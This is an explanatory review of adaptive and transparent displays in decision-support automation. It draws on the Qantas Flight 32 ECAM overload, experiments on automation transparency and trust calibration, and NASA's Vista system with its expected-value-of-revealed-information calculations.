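# Adaptive displays in decision support: showing the automation's complexity only when needed, and the extra automation this adds

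## What does an adaptive display do, and which problem is it meant to solve?

An adaptive display automatically changes what it shows according to the situation or the state of the person using it. Researchers have tested such displays in aviation, space operations, the control of uninhabited vehicles and AI assistants. The display is usually part of a decision-support system, software that analyses a situation and advises a person. That person, the operator, supervises the automated system, makes the decision and answers for it. An adaptive display should show most of the automation's workings only when the operator needs them. The component that chooses what to show, the display manager, is also automated and can choose wrongly.

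### Qantas Flight 32

Airliners already have a partial form of adaptive display, and one accident tested it severely. On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in the No. 2 engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, as the plane climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Fragments tore through the left wing and cut wiring for the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems.

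The pilots learned of the damage mainly through the electronic centralised aircraft monitoring (ECAM) system. When a reading leaves its normal range, ECAM puts the matching checklist on a cockpit screen. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013), ECAM sorts alerts into three levels of severity, places the most important procedure first, and interrupts a procedure when a more serious one arrives. During phases such as take-off, it suppresses many messages that might distract the crew. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, calls the checklists "interactive, adaptive and prioritised" in a caption on the *Photos* page of his website, QF32.aero.

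A pilot in a simulator might work through four of these checklists. In Shorrock's interview *QF32* (2019), de Crespigny recalled that forty queued up within the first second and another sixty over the next few minutes. The crew could not see how many more were in the queue. A fire warning for the broken engine appeared for a second or two, then the earlier overheat warning returned and its 30-second monitoring period restarted. One fuel procedure reset the fuel computers, which brought back the other fuel procedures the crew had already finished. According to the ATSB, the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. De Crespigny said in *QF32 and the black swan* (Flight Safety Australia, 2012) that the crew needed an hour to know what all the threats were.

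Airbus assured the ATSB that every message corresponded to a real condition of the aircraft. De Crespigny disputes this. He told Shorrock that some checklists were wrong and would have made matters worse, and that with so many cables cut, the system often could not tell a missing signal from a reading of zero. Even if Airbus were entirely right, the difficulty would have remained, because ECAM treated the faults one by one. The aircraft had lost 65% of its roll control and had three growing fuel imbalances, but ECAM did not combine these facts to predict whether the pilots would keep control when they slowed down to land. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), a NASA report on cockpit information systems, similarly concludes that the logic was highly capable but could not evaluate the context and adapt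 the crew's actions to it.

The crew got out of this by asking what still worked instead of what had failed. De Crespigny took the idea from Gene Kranz, who had given his engineers the same instruction during the Apollo 13 emergency. It let the crew think of an aircraft with four million parts as something like a light aeroplane, which needs enough fuel, wings, flight controls, wheels and brakes to land. Accounts differ on the timing. Mosier and colleagues write that the crew gave up on the ECAM items and then assessed what they had left, whereas in the ATSB's timeline the crew first completed the procedures, apart from some fuel transfers they thought unsafe, and then went through the systems one by one. The early part of the cockpit voice recording was missing, so the ATSB rebuilt the sequence from other data and the crew's memory. The aircraft landed an hour and fifty minutes after take-off,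 and nobody was hurt.

### Too much and too little

Flight 32 is an unusually clear example of a display that showed its operators more than they could use. Displays can also show too little. Mosier and colleagues cite the Airbus A320 that descended into a mountain near Strasbourg at 3,300 feet per minute. Pilots enter a descent angle in one mode of that aircraft's autopilot and a descent rate in another, and the cockpit setup for an angle of 3.3 degrees looked very much like the setup for a rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed the number but did too little to show how the automation would use it.

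Decision aids are prone to the same fault because their designers often show only the information they judged necessary. The operator then sees a conclusion but has nothing to check it against. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots encountered icing in simulated flight. One version of an aid showed where ice was building up, and another gave commands for dealing with it. Both improved performance when they were correct. When they were wrong, pilots given commands did worse than pilots given a description of the ice, presumably because a pilot who knows where the ice is supposed to be can notice when other evidence doesn't match.

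Operators cannot check the automation's conclusions if the display shows nothing else. But a display that shows everything takes time and attention to read, often when an operator in trouble has little time and checking matters most. Mosier and colleagues also report signs that pilots' performance falls off once clutter passes a threshold.

### What the operator needs to see

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily third parties could discover it. Each factor has a percentage weight that changes from mission to mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, raise or lower a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the student accepts it or picks the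 other, Plan B. The Recommender is right on 80% of missions. On the rest, it misses a relevant condition, miscalculates the effect of one, or does both.

Transparency is how much the display shows of the automation's goals, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty. The usual way of dividing it up comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model with three levels:

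- Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints that went into it.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection.

In the vehicle task, the low-transparency screen shows the recommendation and a table of the weights, which is roughly Level 1. The high-transparency screen covers all three levels. It marks which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each criterion and adds bar graphs of the scores, with a symbol for every condition included in the calculation. If the Recommender misses rain on vehicle 1's route, an operator using the low-transparency screen has to recalculate the scores to discover the error. On the high-transparency screen, a careful operator can see that the rain symbol is on the map but missing from the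 bar.

The model takes its name from situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, each part builds on the one before, so an operator must understand events before predicting them. Chen and colleagues say that the levels of transparency need not build on each other in this way. An operator short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without seeing the reasoning in between. This is a minor point in their report, but adaptive displays depend on it, because if the useful levels vary with the situation, there is a case for varying what the screen shows.

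Workload, the mental demand a task places on the operator, limits the amount of information on the screen. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, although good graphics and projections computed in advance can offset part of the increase.

Adaptive displays are meant to improve trust calibration, the match between an operator's trust in a system and the system's actual reliability. Trust matters because operators can rarely understand their automation completely. According to Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make full understanding impractical. Too much trust leads people to accept bad advice, and too little leads them to reject good advice. Higher trust therefore doesn't show that a display is better. Chen and colleagues point out that showing people more of an unreliable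 system should make them trust it less.

Experimenters usually track this with two measures. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. An operator who accepts all of the Recommender's advice without checking it has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero, and still sends the right vehicle on 80 missions out of 100. A display can therefore raise overall accuracy by making people accept advice more often, without helping them catch any errors, so the two rates have to be read together.

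### Who chooses what appears

Mosier and colleagues distinguish information automation, which calculates, manages and presents information to a crew, from control automation, such as an autopilot. ECAM and the Recommender are both information automation. Such a system can keep information on the screen permanently, let the operator pull it by asking for a specific item, or push it by sending it unasked in anticipation of a need. Mosier and colleagues suggest pushing information about changes in the aircraft's condition and bad weather, as well as warnings that a pilot's input conflicts with the flight plan.

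Almost everything that overwhelmed the crew of Flight 32 was presented automatically. De Crespigny later proposed a "LAND ASAP" button in QF32.aero's *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015). It would invert ECAM's logic on request and give the pilots only the minimum instructions needed to land or ditch at once.

These distinctions give three ways to build the screen for the vehicle task. A fixed display shows the same amount on every mission, easy or hard. The designer chooses in advance whether it shows only the recommendation with its weights or the full set of graphs.

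With an adaptable display, the operator chooses the level of detail. Tatasciore and colleagues built one in which participants asked for low or high transparency on each mission. A participant who is sure of the answer need not ask for more detail. The weakness is that operators have to recognise when they need help, and someone who has been misled may still feel sure.

An adaptive display takes over this choice. Tatasciore and colleagues did not build an adaptive version of their task, but one could include a display manager that opens or closes the graphs depending on the weights. It could keep the graphs closed when the weights are 80, 10 and 10%, because one criterion largely determines the answer, and open them when the weights are 40, 40 and 20%, because the comparison is harder. A condition that makes the display manager reveal or hide something is called a trigger.

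The rule is sensible, but it can fail when a mission looks easy. The Recommender may miss a condition that affects the one criterion that counts, and its advice can then be wrong while the graphs that would expose the mistake stay closed. The operator, who has learned that the graphs open for difficult missions, may even take their absence as reassurance. With a fixed high-transparency screen, the operator could have checked the graphs.

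Something similar happened on Flight 32 after the landing. ECAM normally holds back certain messages until five minutes after the last engine stops. The crew could not shut down the No. 1 engine because the explosion had cut its control wiring, so it ran for about three more hours. The trigger worked as specified, but its designers had not foreseen this situation. Throughout that time, ECAM held back messages that the pilots would ordinarily have seen, even though the aircraft was standing still and leaking fuel.

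The display manager also decides how prominently to show information, which can matter as much as whether to show it. A bright light or a loud alarm gets attention, but it can also distract the operator from other things they should be looking at. On Flight 32, the alarm bell rang, the crew cancelled it, and it rang again with each new warning.

Human-factors researchers often compare automated systems using the four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. In a cockpit, an alarm belongs to the first stage, a suggested diagnosis to the second, a command such as "climb, climb" to the third, and a system that flies the climb by itself to the fourth. Mosier and colleagues advise designers to aim information automation at the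 first two stages, and to supply a traceable rationale whenever it also recommends a decision. A display manager arguably passes through all four stages, although it seems at first to stay within the early ones.

An adaptive display is worth using only if it works better than two simpler alternatives, a well-designed fixed screen and a button that the operator can press to see more detail. That depends on whether showing the detail selectively helps operators accept good advice and reject bad advice at a manageable workload. It also depends on what problems arise when operators rely on a second piece of automation to know when the first one needs checking.

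## Does showing operators more of the automation's reasoning help if it is always on?

A fixed screen that always shows the automation's reasoning is simpler than an adaptive one, and it has no display manager that could choose wrongly. If it let operators catch errors without slowing them down, an adaptive display would be unnecessary. Researchers have tested always-on screens in simulated vehicle control, cockpits, nuclear control rooms and ship navigation. They often help, but mainly by making operators more willing to accept good advice.

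### Six experiments on the vehicle task

The most consistent results come from the task in which students accept or reject the Recommender's choice of vehicle. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, each comparing a fixed low-transparency screen with a fixed high-transparency one. For each measure, they averaged the differences between the two screens, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Their model allowed the true effect to vary between experiments.

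The high-transparency screen showed extra graphs, yet students using it accepted more of the good advice, reached correct decisions faster and reported lower workload. They also trusted the Recommender more and found it easier to use. But their correct rejection rate did not change significantly, so the graphs did not measurably help them catch the Recommender's mistakes.

Two of the six experiments were new, and they gave weaker results than the earlier four. In the first, 73 students saw low- and high-transparency missions in random order, after studying each mission for six seconds without advice. Their hit rate was 92% with high transparency and 88% with low, but high transparency did not make them better overall at telling good advice from bad. In the second, 88 students completed each kind of screen in a separate block of 50 missions. Low and high transparency worked equally well in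 the first block, but in the third and last block, high transparency improved hit rate, discrimination and decision speed by about 0.6 standard deviations each. People apparently need practice before they can read the graphs efficiently.

### Why better discrimination did not catch more errors

Tatasciore and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how well people tell good advice from bad, and bias, which is how inclined they are to accept advice of either kind. Both rose with high transparency. Both measures come from signal detection theory and use two rates. *H* is the hit rate, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, with *z*(0.5) = 0. Then:

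- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance

Suppose an operator with the low-transparency screen accepts 88% of good advice and rejects 70% of bad advice. With the high-transparency screen, the hit rate rises to 94% and the correct rejection rate stays at 70%. Sensitivity rises from 1.70 to 2.08, and bias moves from −0.33 to −0.52. If the Recommender is right on 80 missions out of 100, the operator sends the right vehicle on about 89 missions instead of 84. The operator still accepts bad advice on six of the 20 missions where the Recommender is wrong.

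These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of the pooled results. The operator's sensitivity did improve, since a greater readiness to agree would on its own have raised both *H* and *F*. But the operator accepts more good advice without rejecting any more bad advice. If bias had stayed the same, the gain in sensitivity would have raised the correct rejection rate to about 76%.

This may be a sensible use of the graphs for a student earning a bonus, because most of the advice is right. It is less satisfactory when the operator's job is to stop the automation's occasional serious mistake. As the automation gets more reliable, wrong advice makes up less of the total, so such mistakes also have less effect on overall accuracy.

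*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 participants. Some worked with a Recommender reliable on 65% of missions and others with one reliable on 90%. One screen showed the final scores for each vehicle, and a fuller one also showed how the Recommender had calculated them. People with the fuller screen took 13.5 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others. Their hit rate was 94% instead of 88%, but a hit in this experiment also required them to judge correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

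The fuller screen corrected under-trust but not over-trust. When people saw only the final scores, they used good advice less successfully if it came from the less reliable Recommender. This difference disappeared when the screen showed the calculations. With the fuller screen, people rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. This drop is tentative because the overall test for such an interaction was not significant. But the fuller screen gave no protection against the more reliable Recommender's rare errors, since people with the plainer screen rejected 67% of them. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants inspected the graphs less closely when the advice was usually right. They did not track eye movements, so they could not rule out that people looked at the graphs and failed to understand them.

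In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether the recommendation itself discourages checking. They gave 142 students the task both with and without recommendations. Some students had no additional information, some had the final scores, and some had the scores with their calculations. Students checked the displayed information a little more carefully without a recommendation, judging its accuracy correctly 94% of the time, against 93% with one. But removing the recommendation didn't help them choose a vehicle, and the additional information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

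More detail did not consistently save time in this experiment. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no additional information, 15.7 seconds with the full calculations and 19.9 seconds with only the final scores. Some of the extra time may have come from the instructions, because only students with additional information had to judge its accuracy. But that cannot explain why decisions were slower with final scores than with the full calculations. An operator who sees a score without its calculation has to reconstruct the calculation, so a display manager that hides part of the reasoning could slow people down.

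### Showing confidence instead of reasoning

A display can also show how likely the advice is to be right, which takes much less space than an explanation. The best-known test of this in aviation built on Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), in which pilots whose aid gave wrong advice did worse than pilots with no aid.

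McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then asked whether pilots would use such an aid more selectively if they knew its level of confidence. The aid used a neural network to detect icing and help pilots respond. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also had a graph of its confidence that updated during the flight.

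The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Unlike the pooled vehicle results, these findings are evidence that a permanent display helped operators recover from bad advice. However, some pilots adopted a rule of always rejecting the advice when confidence was low, even when the advice was right.

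Two later experiments found no overall gain from confidence displays. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 vehicle missions each. For about half of the students, the Recommender's advice was labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the training explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%. When the label showed lower confidence, students took longer and rejected more of both the wrong and the good advice. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the group with labels did no better overall than the group without them.

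In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 students steered a simulated ship to avoid an oncoming one. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right and was correct on 24 of 32 turns. Half of the students saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation. They followed 75.3% of the turn recommendations, compared with 72.2% in the other group, and steered no more safely. On the eight turns where Caskade was wrong, students who saw the percentage followed the recommendation 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who did not. This difference was not statistically significant, and eight wrong recommendations per student are too few to be conclusive, but the results give no sign that the percentage helped students catch Caskade's errors.

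Someone who cannot check the advice should reject it only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Low-confidence advice met that condition in the icing experiment, but never in the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Lowest confidence shown | How often that advice was right | Better choice without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Low | 25% | Reject |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | "Somewhat confident" | 60% | Accept |
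| Pharmer and colleagues | 65–69% | 59% | Accept |

A pilot could therefore do better simply by following the graph, while the students could gain only if the label led them to find out what was wrong with a particular recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to the 25% figure as a likely reason why their result differed from that of McGuirl and Sarter.

The percentages in the ship task also understated the difference between easy and hard problems. Caskade was always right on the easy ones, where it displayed 75–80% confidence, but right on only 59% of the hard ones, where it displayed 65–69%. Students may have needed little help to notice the difference. Averaged over both groups, they followed Caskade on 81% of easy problems and 64% of hard ones. The pilots had the further advantage of being able to see whether the aircraft was recovering and reverse a failed response, whereas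 the students could not change course again after committing to a turn.

Pharmer and colleagues had more success when they explained the aid beforehand instead of on the screen. In another experiment, they told 72 students before the task that Caskade took into account the collision rules, which generally favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. Students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They also followed wrong advice less often, at 68% compared with 85%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had also changed Caskade's algorithm. Even so, training may work better than a display for teaching operators the things about an aid that stay the same from case to case.

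### Control rooms and ships

Most of these participants were students, who may use a display differently from someone who knows the work. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed operating crews in three studies in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protection systems and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation took over the plant's operating procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not appear.

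The crews in the third study had both a different kind of automation and a different kind of display, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that designers should not assume that a principle proven on components will carry over to automation that acts as an agent. It might not carry over because a controller has few states, which an operator can take in at a glance, while automation that executes a procedure has a history and a plan, which take longer to follow.

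In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Four levels of transparency varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload, and cancelled the harm that complex traffic otherwise did to their understanding of the situation. The main drawback was that navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn designers to take care in time-critical uses.

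The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stopped it from making a mistake. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* gives some reason to doubt that they would have. In its simulator tests, nautical students and licensed navigators preferred the layers of information that helped them anticipate what would happen next. However, the additional layers did not improve every part of their situation awareness, and the experimenters observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

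Across the wider literature, transparency helps on average. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and found mixed results on workload. A meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) covered both normal operation and automation failures. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it found that transparency improved accuracy, speed and situation awareness, and made people depend more on the automation. Pharmer and colleagues call the gain in accuracy large in one passage and small to medium in another, so its direction is more certain than its size. Such averages also combine very different displays, from raw data to confidence ratings and advance instructions.

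### What makes permanent detail useful?

Whether the extra detail helps depends largely on whether it exposes the error. A confidence percentage can make an operator suspicious but doesn't show what to look for. The vehicle graphs are more specific, but the operator still has to notice that a symbol is missing. If the Recommender includes a condition but miscalculates its effect, the symbol still appears and only the number is wrong. When the advice is correct, the green outlines and shorter bars immediately make it look convincing. This may be why the graphs speed up acceptance more than they improve checking, although the pooled analysis did not test that explanation.

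Greater transparency can make decisions worse even when the graphics are good. In an earlier vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), it lowered the correct rejection rate and made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions in their own experiment to icons and graphs, where other experimenters had often used text. The amount of information on a screen is therefore a poor guide to the burden on the operator, which also depends on how easy the information is to use.

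Practice and time pressure determine whether the operator can do that work. The vehicle graphs showed their advantage only after practice, so a short experiment can miss a display's benefit. An experiment can also overstate the benefit, because students doing one task at a desk have time to read the display and a pilot may not. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments transparency did not offset the harm from high time pressure or a second task.

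The case for selective display is therefore weaker than the problem of clutter might suggest. Practised operators of the vehicle task would probably work more slowly and accept good advice less often if a display manager hid the graphs. Hiding detail makes more sense where operators lack the time to read it, as the navigators' results suggest.

Operators can still miss errors when the detail is always shown, but a signal to look harder may not be enough to help. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft expected their students to make better use of the full graphs when the Recommender was only "somewhat confident". Instead, the students became more inclined to reject the advice, without getting significantly better at telling whether it was right. An adaptive display would have to direct operators to the specific evidence that could show the advice is wrong.

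## How can a system calculate which information is worth showing?

To direct operators to the evidence that matters, a display manager has to work out what they would decide with and without each item on the screen. NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell began building such a system in 1991 for the flight controllers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, set out the mathematics of this project, Vista. For each hidden item, their method calculates how much better the operator's decision would be if the item appeared.

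### Vista at Mission Control

The Shuttle had two large engines for changing its orbit and three banks of small thrusters for steering and holding it steady. If a reading looked wrong during an engine firing, or burn, the operator had to decide quickly whether to continue. Continuing with a failing engine could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping too soon could leave it short of the speed it needed and in some cases force it to ditch in the ocean.

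The main screen showed current readings from all five propulsion systems at once, but not how they had changed over time. Operators often used these trends to confirm a fault, and had to call up other screens to see them. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe those screens as large tables of numbers in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*. An operator in a hurry therefore had a crowded main screen that could still lack the information needed to confirm a fault.

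Vista diagnosed faults with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link carries probabilities. Each large engine had a helium tank with two pressure sensors. In the network, the true pressure influenced both readings, while a possible sensor fault influenced only the reading from that sensor. A real loss of pressure therefore became more likely if both readings fell, and a sensor fault became more likely if only one did. Experts also supplied typical signs of sensor failure, such as a reading that rises when the quantity it measures can only fall. Vista recalculated the probability of every fault whenever a reading changed.

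These probabilities controlled how much the screen showed about each system. In VPROP, the first prototype, each system had its own panel. When the probability that an engine was working normally fell below a threshold, a button for that engine flashed red and the engine's panel expanded from a short summary to a fuller one. The panels kept their positions relative to each other, so operators did not have to search for them. VPROP also listed the possible faults twice, once by likelihood and once by urgency. It calculated urgency by multiplying the probability of each fault by the loss that a delay in dealing with it would cause.

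*Vista goes online* (Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, 1994) describes the next version, Vista-II, which also recommended actions. It ranked four options: continuing the burn, stopping it, or switching to one of two backup configurations. The rankings drew on a survey of all the flight controllers responsible for these burns. When the probability of any fault passed a threshold, Vista-II replaced the summary with a detailed list of faults. The operator could adjust this threshold with a slider and override any automatic choice from a menu. Some faults show a clear pattern at first but later resemble a different fault, so a second slider set the probability at which Vista-II stopped updating its diagnosis.

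Vista-II opened its displays by comparing fault probabilities with thresholds, without calculating the value of the information in them. Horvitz and Barry write that it went into service in 1993, but a May 1994 conference paper by Barry and colleagues describes it as still undergoing certification, so the 1993 date may refer to use before formal approval. In August 1995, the value calculation existed only in a prototype of Vista-III, which used it to highlight critical readings in colour. Horvitz and Barry were still exploring whether the calculation could also expand panels and bring up trends. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but none of the three papers compares operators' decisions with and without it.

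### The value of revealing a reading

Horvitz and Barry's main measure, the expected value of revealed information (EVRI), estimates whether extra detail would change the operator's decision and how much the change would improve it. A threshold on fault probability doesn't account for this, so it can open a panel even when the operator has already reached the right decision from the summary.

Suppose a pressure reading drops during a burn. Either the engine is failing or the sensor is bad, and the operator can halt the burn or continue. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is, here from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

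| | Real failure | Bad sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 80 | 40 |
| Continue | 0 | 100 |

The core display is always on the screen and shows only the current readings. An operator who sees only these readings should put the probability of a real failure at 0.2. The display manager also has the recent trend, which raises the probability to 0.7. The expected utility of each action is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

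| Data used | Probability of real failure | Halt | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core display | 0.2 | 48 | 80 |
| All data | 0.7 | 68 | 30 |

With only the core display, the operator continues the burn, expecting a value of 80. But continuing is worth only 30 when all the data are considered. If the display manager reveals the trend, the operator halts the burn, which is worth 68. The EVRI of the trend is therefore 68 − 30 = 38.

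In general, let *S* be the data already on the screen, *e* the extra item and *D* all the data available to the display manager. The utility of action *a* when the fault is *h* is *u*(*a*, *h*). The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find *a*(*S*), the best action for someone who sees only *S*. This is the action with the highest value of Σ *u*(*a*, *h*) *p*(*h* | *S*), where the sum covers all the possible faults.
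2. Find *a*(*S* + *e*), the best action for someone who also sees the extra item.
3. Work out what both actions are worth given all the data, and subtract:

EVRI = Σ *u*(*a*(*S* + *e*), *h*) *p*(*h* | *D*) − Σ *u*(*a*(*S*), *h*) *p*(*h* | *D*)

Decision theorists more often calculate the expected value of information, which helps someone decide whether to pay for a test. Because the result isn't known yet, they have to average over all the results the test might give. EVRI doesn't require this average because the display manager already has the reading and only has to determine whether to show it.

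An extra item that leaves the decision unchanged has an EVRI of zero. In the example, halting becomes the better choice once the probability of a real failure passes about 43%, so a trend that doubled the probability from 20% to 40% would have no value. The threshold also depends on the mission. If the burn is so important that halting because of a bad sensor has a utility of 0 instead of 40, the threshold rises to about 56%. Vista-II allowed for such differences by letting operators choose the type of burn from a menu, which changed the utilities.

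EVRI can be negative because part of the evidence may be misleading. Suppose the probability is 50% based on the core display, so the operator rightly halts the burn. Based on all the data it is 70%, so halting is still right. If the operator also saw one extra reading that by itself lowers the probability to 30%, they would continue the burn. Revealing that reading alone would lower the expected value by 38 points.

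The best selection is therefore a combination of readings, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty optional items give more than a million. Horvitz and Barry suggest evaluating one item at a time, or predefined groups of related items. Evaluating one item at a time can miss items that matter only together. Two readings that each raise the probability of failure from 20% to 40% have no value separately, but together they can raise it above 43%. Grouping all the trends for one engine would catch many such cases.

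Highlighting has a similar weakness. To decide which readings to colour, the program calculates how much worse the decision would be if each one were hidden in turn. If two readings would each justify halting on their own, hiding just one doesn't make the decision worse, so the program highlights neither.

### Subtracting the cost of reading

The calculation so far leaves out the time it takes to read. The net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI) makes utility depend on this delay as well as on the action and the fault. It compares the best decision after reading the extra item with the best decision the operator could have made sooner without it.

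In the example, reading the trend might cut the value of halting in a real failure from 80 to 50, because the engine suffers damage in the meantime. Halting is then worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47. Continuing is still worth 30, so the gain falls from 38 to 17. The gain reaches zero when the value of halting in a real failure drops to about 25.7, where halting and continuing are equally good. If that value falls by three points for every second of delay, the trend is worth showing if it takes ten seconds to read, but not if it takes 19.

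In this example, the net value never drops below zero, because an operator who finishes reading too late can still continue the burn. It would become negative if the delay also made continuing worse, as it might if reading the trend took the operator's attention away from another problem.

A display manager that followed this rule would hide the trend in the most urgent cases. The operator would then continue the burn, even though halting immediately has a value of 68 in the system's own model. The display could instead tell the operator to halt, which takes almost no time to read. Vista-II did display recommended actions, and Horvitz and Barry say that the same calculation could cover the results of automated reasoning as well as raw readings. But the shorter the time available, the more the calculation favours a bare recommendation over the evidence for it. In the icing experiments, when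 the aid was wrong, commands of this kind hurt pilots' performance more than descriptions of the ice did.

Horvitz and Barry also propose using EVRI without modelling the burden of reading. One option is to show only the smallest set of readings that leads to the action that is best under the full model. This screen would be quick to read, but it would omit evidence against the recommended action unless the operator asked for more.

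### When the operator is not an expert

EVRI assumes that the operator draws the same conclusions from the displayed data as the system's expert model would. Horvitz and Barry thought this was reasonable for live missions, where experts made the decisions. For less experienced operators, they proposed the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), which replaces the best action with a forecast of what the operator will do.

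Write *U*(*a*) for the expected utility of an action given all the data and no added delay, and *U′*(*a*) for its expected utility after the time needed to read the extra item. Then:

EVDI = Σ *p*(*a* | *S* + *e*) *U′*(*a*) − Σ *p*(*a* | *S*) *U*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a* | *S*) is the probability that this operator takes action *a* after seeing *S*. Suppose a trainee who sees only the core display has a 10% chance of halting, and the trend would raise this to 60%. Without the trend, the trainee's decision is worth 0.1 × 68 + 0.9 × 30 = 33.8. With the trend and the delay, it is worth 0.6 × 47 + 0.4 × 30 = 40.2. The gain is 6.4, compared with 17 for an expert. If the trend raised the chance of halting only to 20%, showing it would do slight harm, because the loss from delaying trainees who would have halted anyway would outweigh the gain from those who changed their minds.

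These probabilities are hard to find. Asking trainers to predict a trainee's action for every possible screen would take too long. Instead, Horvitz and Barry asked them to start from the expert network, delete the distinctions and connections that a trainee would not know about, and reassess the probabilities. This produced a model of what a trainee would believe after seeing certain readings. Horvitz and Barry report that tests confirmed these models performed like users at a particular level of training.

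To predict trainees' actions from their beliefs, Horvitz and Barry considered two assumptions. The first is that trainees choose whatever seems best to them, given their beliefs and preferences. The second, more cautious assumption is that the better an action seems, the more likely trainees are to choose it. Horvitz and Barry had not settled which fits real trainees, and suggested studying people with different amounts of training. They saw EVDI mainly as a tool for education, since it could direct a learner to the readings that an expert would consider important.

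### Showing more when trust is low

Vista's measures depend on which faults are likely and how serious each mistake would be. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) instead uses equations that describe how a system changes over time to find the smallest set of readings from which the operator can follow the task. The method also sets a minimum for how much of the system the operator must be able to work out, and raises that minimum when trust is low.

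One example is a robot that moves along a line and carries a camera that can turn. The operator has to keep the robot above a minimum speed. The available readings are position, speed, acceleration and the camera's heading. The method assumes that an operator who sees a quantity can also work out how fast it is changing. Position therefore reveals speed, and speed reveals acceleration. Acceleration does not reveal speed, because the operator would also need to know the robot's starting speed.

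The user information index counts how many independent quantities the operator can work out from the display.

| Reading shown | What the operator can work out | Index | Enough for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Heading | 1 | No |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 1 | No |
| Speed | Speed, acceleration | 2 | Yes |
| Position | Position, speed, acceleration | 3 | Yes |
| Position and heading | All four | 4 | Yes |

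If Γ(*S*) is the index for a set of readings *S*, and *T* is the set of readings that define the task, the method finds the smallest *S* that meets two conditions:

- Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* ∪ *T*). Adding the task's own readings would tell the operator nothing new, so the display already contains enough for the task.
- Γ(*S*) ≥ *k*, where a higher *k* stands for lower trust.

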